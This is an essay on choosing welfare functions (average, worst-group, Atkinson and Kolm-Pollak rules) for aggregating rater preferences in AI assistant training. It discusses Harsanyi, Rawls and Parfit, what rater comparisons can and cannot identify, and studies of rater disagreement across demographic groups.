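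Philosophers have a fix for this called leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. But leximin is not continuous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) explains. A slight change for the worst-off person can reverse its ranking of the options, however much is at stake for everyone else.

The condition about unaffected raters is more controversial. The generalised Gini rules, for example, violate it because they weight people by rank. With three groups, the worst off might count three times, the next twice and the best off once. In an example from the encyclopedia, a change raises one group from 50 to 54 and lowers another from 100 to 90. With those weights, the change counts as an improvement if a third group stands at 70 but as a loss if that group stands at 10, even though the change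 doesn't affect it. This seems odd, and it would make updates harder to assess, since a developer would have to measure users the update didn't affect. The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this dependence on unaffected people because he thinks fairness is about how people fare compared with others.

The scale condition makes priority depend on ratios, so someone at 1 has the same priority over someone at 2 as someone at 4 has over someone at 8. Without this condition, a developer could use any function that gives less weight to gains the better off a person already is. Philosophers call this wider class of functions prioritarian, and the Atkinson family is the most convenient part of it.

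Ratios also require a meaningful zero. Adding 10 points to every utility in the example changes no one's gains or losses, but makes the geometric mean favor A over B, by 17.3 to 17.0. Cousins shows that as the added constant grows, every rule in the family with a finite $\varepsilon$ approaches the mean. The constant doesn't affect which option the mean and minimum objectives choose, so this is a problem only for the rules in between. If one person's utility is zero, the geometric mean is zero however well everyone else does, and the formula doesn't work with negative utilities. A value of $\varepsilon$ therefore means little until the developer has fixed the utility scale.

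Machine learning usually minimises losses instead of maximising utilities, and converting one into the other takes more than changing a sign. Cousins shows that a rule that gives extra weight to large losses generally makes different trade-offs from any rule that gives extra weight to low utilities. The two kinds of rule reliably match only at the average and at the worst case.

### The case for the average

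The best-known defence of the mean objective comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he argues that a moral judgement is one people make without regard to their own position. He imagines an observer who must choose between societies and has an equal chance of becoming any member of the one chosen. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which is the same as average utility when the chances are equal. Choosing between the three assistants, this observer would have an 80 percent chance of joining the majority and would choose A.

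The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that the observer should be more cautious and give bad outcomes extra weight, which leads to a generalised Gini rule. Harsanyi considered a related objection, that utilities estimated from people's gambles reflect only their taste for risk. He replied that they measure how much things matter to people. For example, someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 shows that $1,000 matters to them at least a thousand times as much as $5. On his view, a cautious observer would count the importance of bad outcomes twice.

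A more basic objection is that actual users don't face the observer's gamble. The minority using assistant A gets a 2 every time, with no 80 percent chance of a 9. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Harsanyi and John Rawls disagree about moral ideals, not about the right way to handle risk. Harsanyi's model treats people impersonally, as positions the observer might occupy, whereas Rawls wanted terms that separate people could accept from one another.

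Harsanyi's second argument, his 1955 aggregation theorem, does not rely on an imaginary observer. It assumes that each person's interests follow their expected utility and that society also ranks risky options by the expected value of some score. It also assumes a condition called ex ante Pareto, under which society should be indifferent between two options that offer everyone the same expected utility, and should prefer one option to another if it offers somebody more and nobody less. The score must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. If everyone counts equally, society ranks options by their average utility.

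Rules other than the average can lower every rater's expected utility, as a case adapted from the encyclopedia shows. Suppose a coin toss will leave one of two raters with a utility of 80 and the other with 20, so each can expect 50. The alternative gives both of them 41 for certain. The geometric mean of 80 and 20 is 40, so a developer with $\varepsilon = 1$ chooses the certain 41, which lowers each rater's expected utility by 9 points.

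Prioritarians can accept the conflict, on the grounds that it arises for any rule that depends on how utility is distributed. They can also deny that a person's interests follow their expected utility, since many people would choose a certain 41 over an even chance of 80 or 20. If people's aversion to risk exactly matches the aversion to inequality built into the rule, the conflict disappears.

Another option, ex ante prioritarianism, calculates each person's expected utility first and then gives priority to people whose expected utility is low. Its drawback is that it ranks the coin toss above a certain 49 each, even though giving priority to the worse off would make the equal result better whichever way the coin lands.

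For AI assistants, this last option seems the most attractive. A user has many conversations, so ordinary bad luck tends to even out, but a mismatch between the assistant and the user's values does not. It therefore makes sense to average each rater's utility over their own conversations and then apply $\varepsilon$ between raters. Applying it to single answers could work against the people it is meant to help. The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve make this point with a patient who may develop either a severe or a slight impairment. One treatment would leave her with a utility of 4 or 7, with equal chances, and another with 2 or 10. The second gives her a higher expected utility, 6 against 5.5, but a rule that sums the square roots of utilities ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) picks the first. Since no one else has a claim, it is hard to see why she shouldn't have the treatment with the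 better prospects. The case for averaging first is weaker if an assistant can do serious harm in one conversation, because later good answers may not make up for it.

### The case for the worst-off

Developers and researchers often call the worst-group objective Rawlsian, after the difference principle in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which judges economic inequalities by what they do for the least advantaged. Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position. He argued that they would have no basis for assigning probabilities to the positions they might occupy, and that they would protect themselves against the worst one.

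Harsanyi thought this decision rule, known as maximin, was irrational. A New Yorker who followed it would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. He added that refusing to use probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, since anyone who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were certain.

But an argument against maximin as a rule for gambling doesn't settle whether it is a good rule for sharing. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called the two "very different things" and set out to defend the rule for sharing without relying on the rule for gambling.

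Harsanyi's other examples are about dividing limited resources. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia, one otherwise healthy and the other with terminal cancer, who would gain a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another, society could slightly improve the condition of one severely disabled person, but only by denying higher education to many others. The difference principle requires this however small the improvement and however many people lose their education.

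This is the most serious objection to the worst-group objective, and a similar one against leximin appears in the encyclopedia. In its example, everyone in a large group has a serious chronic illness, and one of them also gets headaches. Leximin would choose to keep that person's headaches from getting slightly worse over curing thousands of the others.

Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", meant for designing a society, not for a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept" because the same choices arise when a country divides its health budget among hundreds of thousands of patients. He asked how many people must be involved before morality changes.

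Rawls's position is stronger if the distinction is about what is being shared and not the number of people. His principles apply to a society's basic institutions. They first secure equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and then a share of what he called primary goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes these as all-purpose means, including income and wealth, that people need whatever their aims. Primary goods don't include satisfaction, so people with expensive tastes don't count as the least advantaged just because an ordinary income leaves them dissatisfied.

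Maximising the lowest satisfaction with an AI assistant is therefore a different proposal, and Rawls's arguments don't automatically support it. The least satisfied group may be people whom the assistant fails badly, but it may also be people who are hard to please or who have found that low ratings get results. The Rawlsian case would be stronger for an assistant that people have to use to claim benefits or deal with a court, because opportunities and legal rights would be at stake and an unhappy user couldn't go elsewhere. Even then, his arguments would support equal access and reliable help more directly than equal satisfaction.

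Rawls also linked the difference principle to Immanuel Kant's demand that people treat one another as ends and not merely as means. He thought that if society passes over one person because another would benefit more, it uses the first for the second's good. Harsanyi found this forced, because declining to give someone a resource isn't the same as using them, and if it were, ignoring a great need to meet a trivial one would be worse than passing over someone who would benefit less.

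Setting a minimum standard keeps some of the protection without going to the extreme. Under a view called sufficientism, helping people below some threshold comes before everything else, and above it only the total matters. With a threshold of 5, this rule picks assistant B, because B brings everyone up to the threshold and has a higher average than C. With a threshold of 5.5, it picks C. So the rule can still impose a large loss on most people for a small gain to a few, and the result depends on where the developer sets the threshold. A threshold is easier to justify when it marks a real difference, such as between a useful assistant and a useless one, than when it is a point on a rating scale.

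### The case for extra weight

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known defence of the middle position in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995). He starts from an example by Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the disabled child would get treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Parfit gives the healthy child a utility of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The suburb has the higher total, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child who was worse off.

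Someone might choose the city because they value equality. Parfit argued that this explanation faces what he called the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then a disaster that makes the better off as badly off as everyone else is in one way an improvement, even though it helps nobody. Most egalitarians also care about people's welfare and would say that the disaster makes things worse overall. Parfit (2012) replied that this doesn't answer the objection, because they still count the end of inequality as a point in the disaster's favour.

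Parfit's alternative, the priority view, is that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The priority depends on how badly off someone is, not on how they compare with others. He gives the analogy of people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

A team that aims to reduce the Atkinson index could meet its target by making the product worse. Suppose an update made assistant A worse for the majority, so that everyone had a utility of 2. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the index would improve from 0.12 to a perfect 0, while the equally distributed equivalent would fall from 6.66 to 2. The worst-group objective would score both versions equally, since the minimum stays at 2. Any rule in the family with a finite $\varepsilon$ would score the updated version lower.

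Giving priority to the worse-off and valuing equality can still lead to the same choices. According to a theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any prioritarian ranking can also be produced by subtracting some measure of inequality from total utility. A developer can therefore use the Atkinson family without deciding which of the two reasons is right.

Utilitarians object for a different reason, that giving priority to the worse-off may be only a change of units. If a rule adds up the square roots of utilities, one could rename the square roots "utilities" and say that the rule maximises their total. The answer is that utility has to mean something before anyone applies a rule to it. Even if two people receive benefits of the same size, we can still ask whose benefit matters more. This answer is convincing in principle, but it assumes a measure of utility that someone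 can defend independently of the rule, and star ratings may not be one.

The priority view doesn't say how much priority to give the worse-off, and this seems the hardest objection to answer. On Parfit's numbers for Nagel's children, a judge needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 1.9 to choose the city, so the geometric mean, which corresponds to $\varepsilon = 1$, would choose the suburb. Using the mean or the minimum doesn't avoid this judgement, because the mean is equivalent to setting $\varepsilon$ to zero and the minimum to setting it to infinity.

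### Settling on a value

A developer can make the choice of $\varepsilon$ more concrete by asking how much more a small gain should count for a rater at 4 than for a rater at 8. If it should count twice as much, $\varepsilon$ is 1, and if it should count four times as much, $\varepsilon$ is 2. An $\varepsilon$ of 15.6 would make it count about 50,000 times as much. Few people would choose a weight that large or count the two gains exactly equally.

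People who agree on that much can still disagree about whether $\varepsilon$ should be 0.5 or 3. Sometimes the exact value won't matter; in the example, assistant B ranks first at any value from 0.8 to 15. In other cases it will, as Atkinson found when he ranked countries by inequality and the order depended heavily on the value he used. A developer could rank candidate assistants over a range of values and publish the points at which the ranking changes. People outside the company could then see what they would have to believe to prefer a different assistant.

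High values also create a statistical problem, because they make the result depend on small groups about which there is little data. Cousins trained a model on a standard dataset to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. About 85 percent of the people were white. Cousins measured the model's losses for five racial groups and gradually put more weight on the groups with the highest losses. Black people, who made up 9.6 percent of the data, benefited first, and Native Americans, who made up about 1 percent, benefited sharply at higher settings. Results on new data generally improved for these groups too, but the gap between results on the training data and on new data widened, especially for small groups. The task was much simpler than training an assistant, but sparse data is likely to be at least as much of a problem when the "utilities" are opinions about open-ended answers.

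The worst-group objective can still be useful to a developer who doesn't adopt it. Harsanyi criticized maximin but thought it was a good approximation for some practical problems, because it needs less detailed comparison between people. He also pointed out that its results set a limit. If a maximin analysis puts the best top tax rate at 50 percent, a utilitarian can conclude that the rate should be no higher. Similarly, training one version for the worst-served group shows the most the developer could do for that group. In the example that maximum is 5.5, and assistant B already gets the minority to 5 while leaving the majority 1.9 points better off than C does.

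## Putting raters' satisfaction on a common scale

We compared assistants A, B and C as if the raters' utilities were known, but developers don't observe utilities. They have to estimate them from comparisons, clicks and ratings before applying a welfare function. Errors in these estimates affect some objectives much more than others, because the objectives depend on different facts about how one rater's utility compares with another's.

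### What each objective needs to know

Under the mean objective, a developer choosing whether to replace A with B has to know whether the minority gains more in total than the majority loses, but not which group is better off. Under the worst-group objective, the developer has to know who is worst off under each option, and the size of everyone else's gains doesn't matter. The Atkinson family requires both kinds of information. It also requires a zero that means the same for everyone, because its weights depend on ratios.

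Economists check what information a rule uses by rescaling the utilities. If a change to the numbers never alters the rule's ranking, the rule doesn't use the information that the change destroys.

| Objective | What must be comparable between raters | Changes that never alter the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Differences | Adding a different constant to each rater's utilities, or multiplying everyone's by the same positive number |
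| Minimum | Levels | Any stretching or squeezing that preserves order and is the same for everyone |
| Atkinson, with ε above 0 and finite | Differences, levels and the zero point | Multiplying everyone's utilities by the same positive number |

These results come mainly from the economists Amartya Sen, Claude d'Aspremont, Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts. Roberts explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006) that they also work in reverse, so knowing what can be compared between people narrows the choice of rule. If only differences in utility are comparable, a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences, leave only weighted sums of utilities. Treating all raters alike then leaves the mean. If only levels are comparable, the same conditions plus some concern for the worse off lead to the minimum. If nothing is comparable, the only remaining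 rule is to follow one person's preferences, even if each person's utility is measured precisely on their own scale.

Roberts also shows why the Atkinson family needs more than comparable levels and differences. Suppose a rule ranks 10 for each of two raters as equally good as 8 for one and 14 for the other. Without a fixed zero, doubling every distance from 10 changes nothing meaningful, so the rule must also rank 10 each as equally good as 6 and 18. It therefore can't give the worse-off rater more weight as that rater falls further behind.

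There is a family of rules that gives priority to the worse off without a zero. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe the Kolm-Pollak rules, which maximise

$$-\sum_i e^{-\gamma u_i}.$$

Under these rules, the priority given to the worse-off of two raters depends on how many points apart they are, and a larger $\gamma$ increases it. Adding the same constant to everyone's utility doesn't change the ranking, but the rules need a fixed unit and still need levels that are comparable between raters.

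### What comparisons leave open

From comparisons, a developer can learn how much more a rater gets from assistant B than from assistant A, but not how well either one serves that rater. This is because adding a constant to all of a rater's scores for a prompt leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged. The constant can differ between prompts, but averaged over prompts, it changes the rater's utility from every assistant by the same amount.

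Suppose the minority's utilities are really 4 points higher than the example assumed, so that A, B and C give them 6, 9 and 9.5. The gaps are the same as before, so minority raters would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The objectives nevertheless respond differently:

| Added to the minority's utilities | Mean picks | Geometric mean (ε = 1) picks | Minimum picks |
|---|---|---|---|
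| 0 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | A | B |
| 6 | A | A | A |

Adding 4 to the minority's utilities raises the average by 0.8 for every assistant, so the mean's ranking doesn't change. The minimum rule switches from C to B, because the majority is now the worse-off group with both assistants, and its utility is 7.5 with B and 5.6 with C. Adding 6 is enough to make the minimum rule pick A, which it originally ranked last. A Kolm-Pollak rule with $\gamma = 0.5$ also switches, from B to A, when 4 is added. The developer could not work out which row of the table is true even with an unlimited number of comparisons.

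The mean has a problem too, because comparisons don't separate how strongly raters feel from how consistently they choose. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) multiply utility by a consistency parameter, which plays the same role as $k$ in the results on distortion. Only the product of $k$ and the utility gap can be estimated from the data. A rater with a gap of 2 and a $k$ of 1 picks the better answer 88 percent of the time, and so does a rater with a gap of 1 and a $k$ of 2. If training assumes the same $k$ for everyone, people who choose consistently will appear to care more.

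In the example, if minority raters are twice as consistent as majority raters, their fitted gaps double and A and B tie under the mean. If they are even more consistent, B wins. The error could easily go the other way. Raters who are hurried or working in a second language probably choose less consistently, which would make their preferences look weaker than they are.

Pooled training has a related weakness, because its ranking of answers can change even when raters' utilities don't. In Shirali and colleagues' example with three answers and two types of rater, halving everyone's consistency reverses DPO's ranking of $y_1$ and $y_2$ when all three answers appear equally often.

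### Why only weighted sums are well defined

Shirali and colleagues turn the problem of levels into a general result, their Proposition 3.1. Let $f$ be a rule that takes the rewards that different types of rater get from an answer and returns one number. Suppose $f$ puts the answers in the same order for every set of rewards that fits the comparisons. Then, under mild conditions, $f$ must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant:

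$$f(r_1,\dots,r_m) = c + \sum_{u} w_u\, r_u.$$

The proof starts from the fact that adding any constant to any type's rewards fits the data equally well, so it must not affect the order of the answers. According to the proof, if the answers cover a wide enough range of rewards, the change in $f$ between two answers can depend only on the change in each type's reward, not on the starting values. The effect of two successive changes on $f$ must then be the sum of their separate effects, and the only continuous functions with this property are linear.

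This argument has a small gap, because a ranking of answers doesn't determine the values of $f$. For instance, the cube of the average reward ranks answers exactly as the average does, but it isn't affine. We can safely conclude only that $f$ must rank answers as some weighted sum would. This still excludes the minimum and the geometric mean (also called Nash welfare), because in the A/B/C example the answer each ranks highest changes when only a free constant changes.

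Shirali and colleagues prefer equal weights because unequal ones need a strong justification, but they accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. If each minority rater counts more than twice as much as each majority rater, the weighted average ranks B above A. Adding a constant to any rater's utilities doesn't change this ranking, so a developer can protect a known minority without having to compare raters' utility levels. But the evidence that this group is disadvantaged has to come from outside the comparisons, and the weights can't adjust to how badly off each rater is.

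The proposition is about what one kind of data can determine, so it does not show that the worst-group objective is a mistake.

Roberts distinguishes meaningless information from information that is meaningful but unavailable. The worst-group objective makes sense only if it makes sense to call one rater worse off than another. It does, because a user whose language the model barely handles is plainly worse served than one who gets fluent help. Raters' levels of satisfaction can therefore be meaningfully compared, and a developer can look for other evidence of them.

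The proposition also covers only rules that score an answer from the rewards for that answer alone. Shirali and colleagues note that this excludes Borda count, because an answer's Borda count depends on the alternatives. It also excludes any rule that first subtracts each rater's reward for some reference answer. The unknown constant appears in both rewards and cancels, so comparisons can determine which group has gained least relative to the reference. The difficulty is then choosing the reference.

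Theorists sometimes just fix the constant. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study training under the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum when it is known which group made each comparison. They model a group's reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features plus a constant $C_0$, which is the same for every group and large enough to keep all utilities positive. They acknowledge that $C_0$ cancels from every comparison, that the best policy may depend on its value, and that their guarantees hold only for the value chosen. Their formula also implies that all groups would be equally satisfied with an answer whose features were all zero, but such an answer has no obvious meaning when the features come from a language model.

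### Ratings, losses and accuracy

The most direct fix is to ask for absolute ratings, but a given score has to mean the same thing from every rater. If one group habitually scores everything 2 points lower, its harsher scoring will look like worse service under the worst-group objective. Labels that describe something checkable, such as "I could not use this answer", should reduce this problem but can't remove it.

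A developer could also ask only whether an answer was better than no answer. This would give raters' scales only a common zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a head-count rule that needs only that zero and ranks options by how many people fall below it. The rule is crude because it ignores how far below zero anyone is, but it would detect an assistant that is useless to a tenth of its users.

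Another approach replaces utility with training loss, which is convenient because training already computes it. But loss measures how hard a group's choices are to predict. If a group splits 60–40 on every pair, even a perfect reward model has an average loss of 0.67, compared with 0.20 for a group that splits 95–5. An objective that targets the highest loss would therefore concentrate on the first group, whose members may hardly care which answer they get. It could overlook a group whose strong preferences the reward model predicts well but the assistant fails to satisfy.

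Prediction accuracy has a similar ceiling, since no model can correctly predict more than 60 percent of the first group's choices on average. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues use a version of accuracy in which a policy "passes" a recorded preference if it makes the preferred option more likely than the other. This avoids comparing levels or strengths. But a mild preference about formatting then counts as much as an objection to a degrading insult, and a policy can pass by a tiny margin.

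### How the reference point decides who is worst off

The remaining repairs measure each group against a reference point of its own. One measures gain over a reference model, usually the model before training. This treats every group's starting position as equally good, even if that model served some groups well and others terribly.

Another option is to measure each group's regret, the shortfall from the best policy for that group alone. Shirali and colleagues mention a version of DPO, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, that minimises a form of worst-case regret. The group that gets a utility of 1 from every assistant the developer can build always has zero regret, so it no longer blocks improvements for others. But a group that nobody can serve well also counts as perfectly satisfied.

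A developer can instead scale each rater's utilities so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes differences in consistency as well as the unknown constants, but assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone. A rater who sees little difference between the answers gets as wide a scale as one who finds some of them harmful. According to the encyclopedia, comparisons based on people's most and least preferred options also have problems with expensive tastes and adaptive preferences. For example, someone with extravagant wishes looks deprived, while someone who has learned to expect little looks content.

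Zhong and colleagues use this scale in their opening example. Two equal groups rank three answers in opposite orders and give their first, second and third choices 1, 0.5 and 0. Both the minimum and the geometric mean pick the middle answer, which seems a sensible compromise. If the second group's utilities were all 1 point higher, both rules would pick the answer that group likes least, even though both groups would still compare the answers in the same way.

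Switching between these reference points changes which of assistants A, B and C is best under the worst-group objective. Each cell gives the majority's score and then the minority's. The two reference models are invented.

| Measure | A | B | C | Minimum picks | Worst off with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 9 / 2 | 7.5 / 5 | 5.6 / 5.5 | C | Minority |
| Gain over a model that gives 8 / 1 | 1 / 1 | −0.5 / 4 | −2.4 / 4.5 | A | Majority |
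| Gain over a model that gives 5 / 4.5 | 4 / −2.5 | 2.5 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 1 | C | Minority |
| Regret, as a negative number | 0 / −3.5 | −1.5 / −0.5 | −3.4 / 0 | B | Majority |
| Share of own range | 1 / 0 | 0.56 / 0.86 | 0 / 1 | B | Majority |

The second row is the most worrying. When the model already neglects the minority, A looks perfectly fair because both groups gain 1 point, and B looks unjust to the majority. An objective meant to protect the worst off can therefore preserve an old disadvantage.

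Regret and range scaling also depend on which options the developer considers. Suppose someone proposes an assistant D that gives the majority 0 and the minority 10. D would never win, because its lowest scaled score is 0, but including it widens the minority's range. This lowers the minority's scaled score for B to 0.375 and for C to 0.44, so C now has the highest minimum score instead of B.

Some training methods normalise scores with each group's own history. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, generates several answers to a prompt and measures each reward against the batch's average, in standard deviations. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, a paper from Apple, use the running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of each preference cluster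 instead:

$$\tilde A = \frac{R-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

Wang and colleagues argue that some preferences, such as a taste for highly technical answers, are harder to satisfy than others. In their illustration, a majority cluster has an average reward of 0.8 and a minority cluster 0.3. An answer that earns 0.3 from the minority counts as average, as does one that earns 0.8 from the majority. In a film-recommendation test with four options, their method predicted users' next film 65.77 percent of the time, against 63.79 percent for the standard method. These figures are averages over users, so they don't show how the worst-served cluster fared.

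The method is reasonable for learning what each cluster likes. Subtracting a cluster's mean reward should have little effect on which policy is best on average, although dividing by the spread gives more weight to clusters whose rewards vary little. Using the normalised scores to find the worst-served group would be a mistake, because normalisation removes the gap between 0.8 and 0.3, which may be what the developer is looking for.

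No reference point is neutral, but some are easier to defend. The encyclopedia suggests that measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do, may allow sounder comparisons than measures of satisfaction. For an assistant, that could mean checking whether users completed a form correctly or got working code. Such measures don't exist for tone or humour, so there a developer would do better to compare several reference points and see which conclusions hold for all of them. In the table, the minority is worse off or tied under A in every row, but which group is worse off under B depends on the row.

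## Deciding whose bad outcomes count

With assistant B, the minority's average utility is 5. Every minority rater might have a utility of 5, or half might have 9 and half 1. An objective that compares the majority's average with the minority's gives both cases the same score, but one that compares individual raters would treat the second as far worse. The worst-group objective and the Atkinson rules are therefore both incomplete until the developer decides which units to compare, such as group averages or individual raters.

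### Four kinds of unit

| Unit | Data it needs | Whom it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Declared groups, such as age or ethnicity | Raters' answers to questions about themselves | Badly served people spread thinly across groups, and minorities within a group |
| Groups inferred from behaviour | Many judgements per rater, linked by an identifier | People with few judgements, and minorities too small to form a cluster |
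| Single raters | Many judgements per rater, on a scale that means the same for everyone | People who never give feedback |
| The worst-served fraction, without labels | A loss or rating for each case, and a minimum group size | Groups smaller than the chosen fraction |

The largest groups hide the most differences among their members. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, one of which chooses an option 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall 50–50 split. The same can happen with subgroups inside any group a developer uses.

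Averaging over smaller groups hides fewer dissatisfied people, but chance plays a larger part in which group looks worst. Suppose 20 groups are all equally satisfied, with a true average of 6 out of 10, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. With 25 ratings per group, the lowest group average will typically be about 5.25. With 400, it will be about 5.8. The problem is hardest when each group is a single person, because each person gives few ratings. If 1,500 equally satisfied people each rate six conversations, the lowest personal average will typically be about 3.3, and a developer who targeted that person would be training the assistant on random variation.

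A common remedy is partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly when the group has less data. This reduces false alarms but can conceal real problems. If groups' true averages typically differ from the overall average by about half a point, pooling would shrink the observed shortfall of a group of 25 from 2 points to about 1.2.

### How much raters disagree within and between groups

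DICES, a dataset from Google, has many raters for each item, unlike most preference data. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and kept the 104 whose work looked reliable. About 60 percent of their ratings were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure". The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34 percent of the conversations, usually because the expert thought the conversation was unsafe and most raters didn't.

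*GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) used these ratings to test whether people agree more with members of their own group than with everyone else. It measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratio of agreement within the group to agreement with outsiders is 1 if membership makes no difference.

| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
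|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.97 |
| Men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

All the agreement figures are low, so two people from the same group disagree nearly as much as two people from different groups. Among the groups defined by one attribute, only Latine raters had a ratio significantly different from 1. Combinations of attributes matter more. White men agreed with one another unusually often but white women did not, so grouping them together hides the pattern. The men agreed so often mainly because they called conversations safe about three times as often as unsafe. Dividing raters this finely leaves very small samples. There were nine white men and nine Asian women,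 and some combinations of age and ethnicity had only two people, too few to test.

Other safety data give similar ratios within one country and larger ones across the world. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), the ratios for single attributes range only from 0.97 to 1.12. Prabhakaran and colleagues also analysed D3, a set of social media posts that about 4,300 people in eight world regions rated for offensiveness. The ratio in D3 reached 1.31 for North America and 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa.

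Which demographic attribute matters also depends on the task. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to chat with pairs of models and pick the better one. They sampled 22 demographic groups and compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. But age made almost no difference to the safety judgements in DICES, so a developer can't use the same set of groups for every task.

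Some of those shifts in rank are probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models were almost tied. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or only five to seven for each possible pair of models, so Petrova and colleagues used partial pooling.

The choice of raters can also help the average while hurting a minority. PRISM is a dataset of 8,011 conversations between 21 models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, used it to simulate small panels that each chose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels of 100 people, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models with a higher average rating across the US population, but these choices left non-white people worse off. No model was the first choice of more than 45 percent of people.

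All these studies can detect a disagreement only if the answers on offer let people express it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers that reflected different values, such as religious comfort or secular advice for someone grieving. In all five countries, large numbers of people preferred each side. Yet 21 leading models, answering the same prompts in English, almost always gave secular and individualist answers, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

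When a model generated four candidate answers independently, which is the usual method, only 15 percent of the sets included an answer with traditional values. Asking it to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent. The variety of answers matters most for groups inferred from behaviour, because two communities that never see an answer they disagree about will look like a single group.

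Zhang and colleagues then used such varied answers to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median person made 67 comparisons. A developer needs this kind of data to group raters by what they choose.

### Whether demographics predict preferences

If demographic groups are to stand in for groups of people with similar preferences, knowing someone's demographics should help predict their judgements. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (*Beyond Demographics*, 2025) tested this on five datasets (including DICES) with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. They trained a language model to predict how a given person would rate a text for qualities such as offensiveness or politeness. They gave one version only the text, another the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third the text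 and the rater's ID number.

For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions a little and the identification number improved them much more. For new people, demographics added almost nothing. The small gain in the first group came mainly from raters whose combinations of attributes were unusual enough to identify them. An earlier paper, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023), also found no significant gain from demographics in predicting judgements of toxic content.

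However, in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), adding a rater's demographics to the text reduced the average error in predicting their rating from 0.88 to 0.77. Some of this gain may come from recognising individual raters, but it is too large to dismiss. Demographics may also matter more when a text is about the rater's own group.

Declared groups are a poor basis for guessing what an individual wants, but they are still reasonable for checking whether average satisfaction differs between communities, especially those with a history of poor service. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another prefer a certain answer. Two people from the same group agree 52 percent of the time and two from different groups 48 percent, so membership is a weak guide to what any one person prefers. But the groups have opposite majorities, so an assistant that always gives this answer suits one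 group noticeably better than the other.

Groups inferred from raters' choices should fit their preferences better, because the groups are built from those choices. Some worst-group methods, such as MaxMin-RLHF, begin by clustering raters this way. But a cluster that predicts choices well may not correspond to any real community. Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the same clusters appear when the developer resamples the data, and whether they predict answers to new questions. A developer who can't describe a cluster will also struggle to explain why its members deserve priority.

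### Protecting minorities nobody has labelled

A developer may have no information about groups, or may not know which ones matter. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) proposed a method that needs only a lower limit on the size of the groups to protect. If a group makes up 10 percent of users, its average loss can't be higher than the average loss of the worst-served 10 percent. Reducing that second average, called CVaR (conditional value at risk), therefore lowers the highest average loss that any group at least that large could have, including groups the developer hasn't identified.

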